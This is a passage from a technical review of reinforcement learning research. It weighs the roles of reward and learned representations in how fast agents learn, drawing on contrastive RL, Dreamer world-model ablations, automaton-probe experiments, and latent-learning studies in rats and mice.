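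Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, worked out how the representation could drive exploration. Contrastive training pulls $\phi(s,a)$ towards the vectors of the states that follow. If it matches their average exactly, then for a goal $g$

$$\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right]$$

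The right-hand side has the form of an expected return, with $\psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)$ as the reward at each step. The agent therefore behaves as if it were earning a dense reward for visiting states that resemble the goal in its own representation.

At the start of training, all states have nearly the same vector, so they all resemble the goal. Suppose every vector has length 1 and a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction, and the remaining parts of unrelated states are perpendicular to each other. Two unrelated states then have a dot product of 0.81, while a perfectly matched positive pair has a dot product of 1. The encoders can widen this gap by shrinking the component that all the visited states share, since it doesn't help distinguish them. If that component falls to 0, unrelated states have a dot product of 0 and matched pairs still have 1. The visited states then no longer resemble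 the goal, and the agent heads for places it has not yet ruled out. Once it reaches the goal, the goal forms positive pairs with the states along the route. Those states become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat the route.

A step penalty with a value table that starts at zero drives exploration in the same way. Bastankhah and colleagues make a similar comparison with R-MAX, an algorithm that assumes unfamiliar states give the maximum reward. The difference is that the optimistic starting values follow from how the encoders start out rather than from a designer's choice.

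To test whether the agent needed a neural network, the researchers gave each state in the Tower of Hanoi, a small puzzle, its own list of 16 numbers and updated the lists with the contrastive rule. The agent still explored and solved the puzzle. Before its first success, the states it visited most became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar. When the researchers replaced the lists with a table that stored one similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples.

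This is probably because no training pair includes the goal until the agent reaches it. Until then, the scores in the goal's column of the table don't change, just as the Q-learning table stayed at zero before the first escape. With vectors, any change to a visited state's vector also changes its dot product with the goal's vector. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that the form of a representation can affect learning speed, because the task and the contrastive objective stayed the same. But the representation also changed which data the agent collected, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

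Bastankhah and colleagues also altered the representation directly in a four-room maze. When they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal, the agent kept visiting that patch, even detouring to it on successful runs. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and found another way to the goal.

In another experiment, the contrastive agent learned to reach the goal when trained on data from a different algorithm, but not consistently. It succeeded consistently when trained on data from a second contrastive agent that had different random starting values. An agent can therefore learn this way without acting, but it does better with data from an agent pursuing the same goal.

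This explanation has gaps. The proof that visited states lose their similarity to the goal assumes particular starting vectors. There is also no guarantee of sample efficiency, and in the worst case the agent may have to search everywhere. The evidence on unreachable goals is mixed. The small tabular agent eventually covered its whole maze when its goal did not exist, but the neural-network agent that Liu and colleagues tested headed towards an impossible goal and got stuck.

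Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, removed the goal. Their agent receives an intrinsic reward when it later reaches a state whose representation is far from what the encoders predicted from its action. The agent explored robot mazes widely, and adding random noise to its observations did not distract it. As in the single-goal experiments, the method worked poorly when one network replaced the two encoders.

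### Deeper networks and longer tasks

If the representation limits learning speed, a network that can form a better one should learn more from the same amount of interaction. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* by making the encoders and policy much deeper. Their agents pursued many goals, not just one. The scores below are the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its goal.

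| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training hours, 4 layers | Training hours, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushing an object | 308 | 762 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 | 11.7 |
| Humanoid robot | 13 | 649 | 1.5 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 | 46.7 |

Performance often jumped at a certain depth. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers and walked with 16. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall, and performance was still improving at about 1,000 layers. In a maze where the agent first had to move away from the goal, the 4-layer network's values roughly followed straight-line distance, while the 64-layer network's values followed the path around the walls. The better representation removed the misleading signal without changing the goal.

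Wang and colleagues then separated learning from data collection. One network acted and stored its experience, while a deep network and a shallow one both learned from that experience without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the acting network was deep, but both did badly when the acting network was shallow. Depth therefore improved what the agent learned from a given set of experiences, but only if those experiences covered enough of the environment.

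Extra depth did not help SAC or another reward-based algorithm, TD3, even with hindsight relabelling. This suggests that the contrastive objective makes better use of large networks, though SAC learned faster at first in the humanoid mazes. Extra depth also brought little benefit to contrastive learning on fixed datasets.

Even so, the basic method struggles with very long tasks. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards. Ordinary contrastive learning did about as well as the paper's new method with two cubes but fell behind as the towers grew. Curiosity-based methods never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps.

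Park and colleagues place state vectors on a sphere and learn a rotation that represents the passage of time. The agent uses both to calculate waypoints between its current state and the goal, then heads for the farthest one it is likely to reach. It needs fewer waypoints as it nears the goal. With a fixed number of waypoints, or none, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower. The agent's immediate goals can therefore change while the final goal stays the same, but the method still needs a great deal of interaction.

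### Is a goal state a reward in disguise?

In an environment with separate, countable states, the single-goal objective is mathematically equivalent to a reward. Liu and colleagues maximise

$$\rho^\pi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = g)$$

where $P(s_t = g)$ is the probability that the agent is at the goal at step $t$. An agent that receives 1 whenever it is at the goal and 0 elsewhere has an expected return equal to the same sum without the factor $1-\gamma$. This factor is the same for every policy, so both objectives have the same best policy. In a continuous environment, the chance of hitting an exact point is zero, and a probability density takes the place of the 1.

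A goal state therefore specifies a reward, but the agent can learn without receiving that reward. Eysenbach and colleagues use the reward only in their proofs, and their algorithm never estimates it. Agents with the same reward specification can still learn at very different speeds. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared contrastive learning with other algorithms that received the same sparse reward for success. In four scenarios, including battles from the video game StarCraft II, only the contrastive agents ever succeeded. In a fifth, they won almost three times as often as the alternatives.

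These results do not contradict the main claim of *Reward is enough*, because the agent is still maximising something equivalent to a reward. But they are evidence against the idea that the information in the reward signal determines how fast an agent learns. An agent with a reward of 1 at the goal receives only zeros until it first succeeds, yet the contrastive agent learns to grasp and push objects before its first success.

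LeCun's position is stronger on this point, since the encoders learn from observations at every step. But he expects an agent to plan with a world model, and the basic contrastive agent has none. Besides selecting behaviour at the end, the goal also affects which data the agent collects and so what the encoders learn. In the equation from Bastankhah and colleagues, the representation itself produces the dense reward that guides exploration, so it is hard to credit either reward or representation alone.

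In the ten-by-ten maze, a goal state would also give the agent the 6.6 bits about the exit that otherwise come only from reward. But to specify a goal state, the designer must already know what success looks like, and some tasks have no single final state. For example, success in carrying a cup across a room without spilling depends on the whole journey, so a goal state with the cup on the far table is not enough unless the state also records any spills.

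### Goals that the agent chooses for itself

An agent can also train without a goal set by its designer. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) let agents ignore the usual rewards and choose their own goals from the states of three small environments. They compared choosing goals at random, favouring rarely visited states, and favouring goals that the agent reached at an intermediate rate. The agents learned with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, and with hindsight relabelling.

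In Cliff Walking, a grid where a wrong step sends the agent back to the start, these agents found the best route slightly sooner than an agent trained on the environment's rewards. They also learned to reach all 38 reachable cells in about the time the other agent needed to learn one task. On Frozen Lake, where the agent often slips sideways, they took two to three times as long as the reward-trained agent to reach a similar score. Choosing goals of intermediate difficulty worked worst there. Because of the slipping, even a perfect agent reaches some cells only part of the time, so this rule kept choosing goals the agent had already mastered.

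The third environment was a valley with an easy hill on one side and a harder one on the other. The self-directed agents reached the top of the harder hill sooner than the reward-trained agents but did not retain the skill. Only two of the eight reward-trained agents reached it, and one of them then learned to reach it more consistently. On both Frozen Lake and the hills, success on individual goals rose and fell sharply during training even as the average improved. Åström and colleagues suspect forgetting or some other instability in training, since the hill environment has no randomness that could explain these swings.

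A goal state can also make a task harder than it needs to be. On the hills, the task is to reach the top at any speed, but each goal in this experiment specified both a position and a speed. An agent that reached the top too fast therefore completed the task without meeting its goal.

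## Which training signal builds the representation that an agent uses?

The contrastive agents in the previous section learned to push blocks and vault over walls without any reward. Most agents get both rewards and observations, and their errors in predicting either can shape the encoder. To find out which matters more, researchers block one of these signals and retrain the agent. The best-known tests of this kind used Dreamer, a series of agents that learn a world model and practise inside it.

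### How Dreamer learns

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes DreamerV2, which plays Atari games from greyscale pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. Its encoder compresses each picture into a code, $z_t$, of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Each variable takes 5 bits, so the code holds at most 160 bits, compared with 32,768 in the picture. A sequence model computes a running summary, $h_t$, from the previous summary, the previous code and the last action, so the agent can keep track of things that have left the screen. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the representation.

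From this representation, three networks predict the current picture $x_t$, the current reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues ($\gamma_t$). A fourth network guesses the code from $h_t$ alone, without access to the picture. Training reduces the sum over all steps of

$$-\ln p(x_t \mid h_t,z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t,z_t) - \ln p(\gamma_t \mid h_t,z_t) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t \mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

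The first term is the reconstruction error. Apart from a constant, it is half the sum of the squared errors over all 4,096 pixels, whereas the reward term is half the squared error of a single number. The last term measures how far the guess is from the encoder's output. Training reduces it both by improving the guess and by making the codes easier to guess.

Once DreamerV2's world model can predict the next code, it can run without images. Each practice session starts from a situation in the agent's stored experience and lasts 15 steps. At each step, a policy network picks an action, the world model produces the next representation, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. A value network estimates the rewards that would follow the last step. The agent practised on 468 billion imagined states while receiving 50 million real inputs. The world model stays fixed while the policy and value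 networks learn, so reward can shape the representation only through the reward predictor's error.

### Blocking one signal at a time

Training updates the encoder using the sum of the gradients from each term of the loss. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of DreamerV2 in which they blocked one of these gradients before it reached the representation. In the version without reward gradients, the reward predictor still learned to predict rewards from the representation, and the policy still trained on those predictions, but reward errors no longer changed the encoder or the sequence model. In the version without image gradients, the image predictor still learned from the representation, but its errors no longer changed the encoder or the sequence model.

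Each version ran on 55 games for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The average score in the table is a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game. A tie means the two scores were within 5% of each other.

| Version | Average score | Games better than the full agent | Games worse | Games tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| Without reward gradients | 0.24 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
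| Without image gradients | 0.01 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

The agent learned almost nothing without image gradients but did nearly as well as before without reward gradients. Removing reward gradients lowered scores in 22 games and raised them in 15. A fair coin tossed 37 times would give a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so this is only weak evidence that reward gradients helped at all. Reward gradients may have helped a lot in a few games, because the mean score relative to a professional gamer fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without them. Hafner and colleagues put little weight on that measure because it is dominated by a handful of games in which the gamer did badly. They suggest that a representation not tied to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, which could explain why scores rose in some games.

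*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) reports a similar test of DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, on 14 varied tasks. This time the "reward" gradients came from predicting values as well as rewards. Performance again depended mainly on reconstruction. This result is harder to dismiss than the Atari one because a value estimates all future rewards, so it can be informative even at a step where the reward is 0.

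On average, the agent did not do clearly worse when its encoder was trained without reward. This is evidence against the idea that reward determines learning speed by building the representation. However, the Atari scores come from the end of a very long run, so the agents could still have differed in how quickly they learned at first.

### What reward still does in Dreamer

In both tests, the policy learned entirely from predicted rewards. Reward still influenced which experience the agent collected, because the researchers did not train every version on the same stored experience.

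DreamerV3's best-known achievement, finding diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, shows that the reward can contribute in other ways. Hafner and colleagues gave the agent +1 for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to making an iron pickaxe and obtaining a diamond. They call this reward sparse, but it encourages progress through intermediate steps, much like the easier starting points in the corridor with 20 doors. All the Dreamer agents found a diamond within 100 million steps, while PPO and two other algorithms never found one with the same rewards. Dreamer's better learning method clearly helped, but the experiment didn't test it with a reward for the diamond alone.

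The gradient test also puts reward at a disadvantage. The last term of the loss favours codes that are easy to predict, and a constant code is the easiest. Reconstruction prevents this, because an agent cannot reconstruct changing images from a constant code. Without reconstruction, only the errors in predicting rewards and episode endings discourage a constant code, and they do so weakly in a game where most rewards are 0. DreamerV3 limits the problem by switching off the last term once it is small. Even so, the tests show only that reward prediction is a poor substitute for reconstruction inside Dreamer. An agent built to learn its features from reward might do better.

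### Strong agents without reconstruction

MuZero, a DeepMind program, plans with a model that learns from quantities that matter for the task, mainly rewards and values, and does not predict images. It achieved superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go, which shows that a strong agent can learn its representation without a self-supervised loss.

On Atari, DreamerV3 did better than MuZero overall with the same 200 million frames and far less computation, but results varied between games. MuZero scored higher in Beam Rider, a shooting game with frequent rewards (201,154 to 37,073), while DreamerV3 scored higher in Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards (26,432 to 100). This pattern would be expected if reward can build good features only when it is frequent. However, the two agents also plan and explore differently, so the scores can't show whether the training signal caused the pattern.

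Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, made a more direct comparison by changing the training signals within Dreamer. They blocked the reconstruction gradients and had the model predict values as well as rewards. They also added a network that uses the situation before and after each step to predict which action the agent took. MuDreamer did about as well as DreamerV3 on Atari 100k and was more robust when unrelated videos replaced the background of robot-control tasks.

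That second result supports the argument by Silver and colleagues that reward gives an agent a reason to ignore irrelevant detail. DreamerV3 has to encode the video to reconstruct the picture, whereas the video doesn't help MuDreamer predict rewards or its own actions. But MuDreamer doesn't test reward alone, because predicting its own actions is a self-supervised task. Burchi and Timofte found this task particularly useful when rewards were extremely sparse.

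### Self-supervised losses against image shifts

Although self-supervision is important in Dreamer, adding it to an ordinary reward-trained agent often doesn't help, as Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*. They compared self-supervised losses with image augmentation, which randomly crops or shifts each picture before the agent learns from it. Augmentation adds no training objective. The encoder still learns from reward, but it receives many versions of each situation and has to assign them similar values.

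The main experiment used SAC on six simulated control tasks, with 100,000 steps and ten runs for each method. The added losses included reconstructing the picture, recognising whether it had been rotated, and predicting the next state or the reward. Of 19 methods with a self-supervised loss, 11 did no better than the same agent with augmentation alone. None of the individual losses beat DrQ or RAD, two methods that rely on carefully chosen augmentation. Li and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search for the best weighted combination of losses. The best result was slightly better than RAD's but worse than DrQ's.

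The ranking changed on seven Atari games, where augmentation made the agent worse and reconstruction was the only loss that significantly improved it. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, the agent failed to learn without augmentation, and augmentation alone beat the self-supervised methods tested. Li and colleagues conclude that no single loss or augmentation works best in every environment.

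These results count against self-supervised losses as a general remedy, but they don't show that representation is unimportant. On the robot, the agents with and without augmentation had the same reward and number of steps, yet only the one with augmentation learned the task. The difference came from how the encoder treated slightly different pictures. Through augmentation, the designer supplied the knowledge that moving the picture by a few pixels doesn't change what the robot should do. Once the agent had that knowledge, its reward was enough to train the encoder.

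Dreamer may need a self-supervised loss more than SAC does because it learns from experience simulated by running its model forward for 15 steps. Anything missing from the representation will also be missing from that experience. SAC needs only features that distinguish good actions from bad ones in the current situation.

An agent can also get its representation from an encoder pretrained on other images. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several such encoders with ones trained from scratch in agents with world models. The pretrained encoders made the agents no more sample-efficient and no better at coping with unfamiliar settings, although earlier work had found both benefits in agents without world models. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement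 Learning* (2025) disputes the finding about unfamiliar settings, as its title indicates. A world model trained from scratch can also learn from every image the agent sees during the task, so the 2024 result is not evidence that reward builds the better representation.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

Reconstruction counts every pixel equally, which is a weakness when a small object matters. DreamerV2 did unusually badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because the ball takes up a single pixel. An encoder that leaves out the ball gets only one pixel in 4,096 wrong. Three papers from March 2026 replace reconstruction with losses that compare features instead of pixels, as LeCun has long recommended.

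Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, take the raw features that the encoder extracts from a picture and train the agent's representation to match them. For a batch of experience, let $C_{ij}$ be the correlation between feature $i$ computed from the representation and feature $j$ extracted from the picture. The loss is

$$\sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes matching features agree, and the second makes different features carry different information. Together they penalise two kinds of useless representation. If all the features were constant, the correlations would be 0 and every term of the first sum would be 1. If they were all copies of one feature, the first sum would be 0 but every term of the second would be 1.

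R2-Dreamer performed about as well as DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks. It did much better on five tasks in which the researchers had shrunk the important objects, such as a ball reduced to one twelfth of its normal size. Adding random image shifts made R2-Dreamer worse at these tasks, although such shifts had helped a lot in Li and colleagues' control tasks. R2-Dreamer also trained 1.59 times as fast as the researchers' own version of Dreamer because it doesn't reconstruct images, but this reduces computation, not the amount of interaction the agent needs.

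*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss but has the agent predict the features of the next picture. The researchers tested their agent, NE-Dreamer, on four tasks in 3D rooms where it had to remember things it could no longer see. With 50 million steps and networks of equal size, it learned far better than DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the researchers switched the target back to the current picture's features and changed nothing else.

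The reward was the same in every version, so the results show that the choice of self-supervised target can affect learning speed. An agent can match the current picture without remembering an object that has gone out of view, but it may need to remember that object to predict the next picture. On ordinary control tasks, which require less memory, NE-Dreamer only matched DreamerV3. Bredis and colleagues leave open whether the method can replace reconstruction where fine visual detail matters.

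*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) also predicts the features of the next picture. Each agent had a million steps in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft. The Crafter score is higher for agents that unlock many different achievements, and a rare new achievement raises it more than further improvement at something the agent already does well.

| What shapes the representation | Crafter score |
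|---|---|
| Next features and rewards (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% |
| Reconstruction and rewards (DreamerV3) | 14.5% |
| Next features, with reward gradients blocked | 12.7% |
| Rewards, values and past actions (MuDreamer) | 7.3% |
| Rewards, without reconstruction or next features | 3.2% |

All five versions also include Dreamer's term for making codes predictable. The difference between the top two is within the range of chance, and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3 (9.8 against 11.7). The comparisons within Dreamer-CDP are more informative. Removing the prediction of features lowered the score by 13 points, while blocking reward gradients lowered it by 3.5. So the self-supervised loss contributed most, but reward gradients contributed more here than the Atari averages would suggest. MuDreamer scored low, so its good results on Atari do not carry over to every environment.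 Hauri and Zenke think that actions in Crafter provide too weak a signal to learn from.

### Does earning reward teach an agent the hidden state?

So far, representations have been judged by how well the agent performs, which doesn't show what they contain. Theorists have proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, but an agent with a single reward might manage with a shortcut. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this possibility with tasks whose hidden state is known exactly.

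Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent chooses the symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent observes every symbol and the number of steps remaining. It never observes the state, but in principle it can always work it out from the symbols. It gets a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

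Because the machine is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate. If $V(q,r)$ is the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, and $\delta(q,a)$ is the state that follows when the machine reads symbol $a$, then

$$V(q,r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\underset{a}{\text{average}}\;V(\delta(q,a),r-1)$$

For parity, an agent that knows the state and controls the last step always succeeds, and one that doesn't control the last step succeeds half the time, so the best average success rate is 0.75. Allchin calls the success rate divided by this best rate the oracle-normalised reward. Perfect play scores 1, and random play, which succeeds half the time, scores 0.67.

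Allchin tested whether the agent had learned the state by training a linear classifier to read it from the network's internal activity. The "probe gap" is the classifier's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The same kind of network learned the state perfectly when trained on the correct answers, so a low probe gap in a reward-trained agent was not due to a lack of capacity.

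### The same reward with two algorithms

Allchin first compared two learning algorithms, A2C and the generally stronger PPO, using two versions of each. One version gave every action full credit for the final result, and the other gave earlier actions less credit. The second task is to make a binary number divisible by 3. Random play scores 0.48 on it.

| Algorithm and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
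|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted credit | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted credit | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The reward specification was the same throughout, but PPO learned one task almost perfectly and A2C with full credit learned neither. With five times as much training, A2C caught up on divisibility by 3, with a reward of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34, but it never did better than random play on parity. How much an agent learns about the state from a reward therefore depends on the learning algorithm, as Booth and colleagues found for performance.

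A dense reward also taught the agent a better representation. When Allchin added potential-based shaping, with the calculated chance of success as the potential, the probe gap rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on divisibility by 3, about as high as when the network had to predict the true state directly. Wiewiora had suggested that shaping might offer more than good starting values when the potential depends on something missing from the agent's own representation, as it does here. But the designer had to know the hidden state to compute this reward.

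### Why some states are hard to learn from reward

In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity is an example, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. A machine that stores only the last symbol is not a permutation automaton, because reading a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before. An agent can track that machine's state with a short memory, but in a permutation automaton an early symbol still affects the final state.

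The final reward gives little information about these early symbols. If the agent chooses a symbol in the parity task and the environment later adds a random one, even and odd become equally likely whatever the agent chose, so its choice doesn't affect its average reward. The choice affects the average only if the agent controls every remaining step. With $s$ steps left, the chance of that is $0.5^s$, or about 1 in 1,000 at ten steps from the end. This argument assumes that the agent's later choices ignore the intervening symbols, as they do at the start of training. An agent that has learned to react to those symbols can avoid the problem, so Allchin offers the argument as a possible explanation for slow learning, not as a proof that learning is impossible.

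Allchin then generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained PPO agents on each in five runs. An agent failed the probe if the classifier averaged less than half of the possible improvement over guessing.

| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the probe | State learned, but reward below 0.85 | State learned and reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
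| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The 83% failure rate for permutation automata held up when Allchin changed the probe, and it fell no lower than 75% when the threshold changed. It is not an estimate for everyday tasks, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, which are rare among random automata. None of the automata reconstructed from seven real records of business and hospital processes was a permutation automaton, and the agents could learn them. But an automaton based on the check digits in product barcodes was a permutation automaton, and agents failed to learn its state.

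Agents rarely earned a high reward without learning the state. Of the 106 automata where agents failed the probe, only two had an average reward of at least 0.85. More often, agents that failed to learn the state from a single reward at the end also failed to learn the task. Learning the state did not guarantee a high reward, however. In a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe gap was 0.62 but the reward was only 0.41, so the agent had the information it needed and still chose badly.

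### Small clues about the state

In the last of these experiments, Allchin changed what the agent could observe. The task was to make a binary number divisible by 5. At each step, the agent saw an extra symbol that identified the true state with probability $\beta$ and was otherwise random. In some runs, the agent was also trained with a self-supervised loss to predict this symbol before seeing it.

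| Condition | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra symbol always random ($\beta = 0$), with prediction loss | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, without prediction loss | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| $\beta = 0.1$, with prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.47 |

With both the clues and the prediction loss, the agent learned the state as well as a network trained on the correct answers. Most of the improvement came from the clues. The prediction loss added more on episodes longer than those in training, where it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80. When the extra symbol was always random, predicting it could not teach the agent the state.

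The clues were very weak. If the five states are equally likely, a symbol with $\beta = 0.1$ matches the true state 28% of the time instead of 20%. This is about 0.03 bits per step, or half a bit over an average training episode of 18 steps, while the final reward can carry up to 1 bit. Strictly, the clues added no information, because the agent could have worked out the state from the ordinary symbols. Their advantage was probably timing, which a count of bits doesn't measure. Each clue relates to the state at that moment, whereas the final reward comes after random symbols have hidden the effect of earlier choices.

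Allchin also tried the method on Qwen2.5 language models, which were already pretrained on text. Before any reinforcement learning, a probe of the 3-billion-parameter model identified the state in the divisible-by-5 task with 61% accuracy on eight-step episodes, compared with 20% for guessing. Three PPO runs then failed to improve the reward and barely changed the probe's accuracy. For these models, the representations they had before reward training mattered more than what they learned from it.

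## Does learning without reward speed up later learning?

Allchin's language models had useful representations before they received any reward. An agent that learns by acting might gain a similar advantage by exploring before it has a task. Psychologists began testing this idea with rats in the 1920s.

### Rats that knew the maze before the food arrived

In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day and counted how often they entered blind alleys. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third day and another from the seventh. Until then, the two later groups ate only in their home cages, some time after the run. Their errors hardly fell while the maze contained no food, but dropped sharply in the days after they first found some. Blodgett called this latent learning, because the rats had apparently learned the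 maze without showing it.

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a 14-junction maze. Rats that found food from the first day improved steadily, and rats that never found any improved only a little. A third group began finding food on the eleventh day. According to *Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, this group caught up with the rats that had always found food and then ran the maze even faster.

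The result conflicts with an influential theory that the psychologist Clark Hull developed over the next two decades. *The Nature of Reinforcement & Its Effects On Acquisition* explains that, in Hull's theory, an animal learns only if a reward follows its response, and each further reward strengthens the habit a little more. By this theory, the late-fed rats should have been beginners on day 11. A tabular Q-learning agent would have been a beginner at that point, and its first junction would have had no value until the fourteenth meal.

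The rats needed far fewer meals than that. Before the twelfth run, the late-fed group had found food in the maze once, while the always-fed group had found it 11 times. Both groups had completed 11 runs, so exploring without food reduced the number of rewards the rats needed but not the amount of practice. Tolman concluded, as Ormrod (2008) puts it, that reward influences performance rather than learning. That conclusion leaves reward with only one of the three roles described in the first section, selecting behaviour.

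Those who held that learning requires reward replied that getting out of the maze is itself a small reward, which could explain why even the rats that never found food improved slightly. If each exit strengthened the correct turns, the late-fed rats had already been rewarded ten times by day 11, and the food merely gave them a reason to use what they had learned. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps* (Jensen, 2006) reviews 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticises the persistent claims that these experiments prove reward unnecessary and that behavioural theories cannot explain them.

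Jensen is right that the experiments do not rule out a small reward. But if the rats learned about as much from leaving an empty maze ten times as from ten meals, the size of the reward hardly affected how fast they learned. That is a problem for the view that reward determines learning speed.

Another possible explanation is that the late-fed rats had simply got used to the apparatus. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats only got used to confinement before the rewarded runs. Others explored the maze for five days, with each run ending at the empty spot where food would later appear. The type of exposure significantly affected how the rats learned once there was food.

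The successor representation in that paper's title gives one account of how latent learning could work. For each pair of places, the animal learns how often it can expect to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits counting less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(s_t = s')$ is 1 when the animal is at $s'$ and 0 otherwise, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. The animal can learn $M$ without any reward. If it then finds a reward of 1 at the end of the maze, where each run stops, it only has to update one number in $R$ to get the value of every place in the maze. For example, at a discount rate of 0.9, a junction that usually leads to the reward in 5 steps has a value of about 0.59, and one that usually leads there in 12 steps has a value of about 0.28.

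The contrastive agents described earlier learn much the same quantity but use neural networks instead of the table. In both cases, what the learner knows depends on how it behaved while exploring. A rat that wandered aimlessly learns an $M$ that describes aimless wandering, which may be why the design of the exposure matters.

Tolman also argued that rats have a cognitive map, which would let them take shortcuts they had never tried. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) analyses 46 attempts to replicate his best-known shortcut result, only a few of which succeeded. The paper does not reject cognitive maps in general, since other evidence supports them. Latent learning doesn't require such a map, because a rat can learn a successor representation entirely from routes it has already taken.

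### Ten days of running past leaves and bricks

*Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks* (Zhong, Baptista and colleagues, 2025) tested latent learning with a better control for familiarity. Mice ran on a ball in front of screens that showed two virtual corridors in random order. The corridor walls displayed crops from photographs of natural textures, such as leaves or bricks. In one corridor, a mouse could earn water by licking a spout while it was in the second half of the corridor.

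Before this training, 11 mice had run through the same two corridors for ten days without water rewards. Another seven had run through corridors with striped walls, and five had not seen any virtual corridors. All 23 then trained on the task for five days. On the first day, the water came automatically, and from the second day the mice had to lick for it.

The mice that already knew the textures learned to tell the corridors apart faster. One of them stopped licking in the unrewarded corridor after about ten trials. The other two groups did not tell the corridors apart on the first day of active training, though all three groups did well by the fifth. The striped-wall group had as much practice with the ball, screens and running as the texture group, so the advantage came from having seen the particular images. However, the groups were small.

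The pretraining did not reduce the total amount of experience, because it took ten days and the whole task took only five. Even if it had saved all four days of active training, a mouse would have needed to learn three such tasks to make up the time.

Zhong and colleagues also recorded up to 90,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of other mice. In mice that saw the corridors, with or without water rewards, more neurons in areas towards the middle of the brain came to respond selectively to one corridor or the other. This did not happen in mice that saw only stripes. The unrewarded mice even developed more distinct neural responses to two crops of the same leaf photograph.

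One signal developed only in the mice that trained for water. Some neurons nearer the front of their visual cortex grew more active in the rewarded corridor, starting several seconds before the first lick, and fell quiet when the water came. This fits the idea that the visual system learns its representation from observation, while reward teaches the animal what to expect and do. However, the recordings and the test of learning speed used different mice, so the faster learners may have benefited from some other change in the brain.

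### What people bring to a new video game

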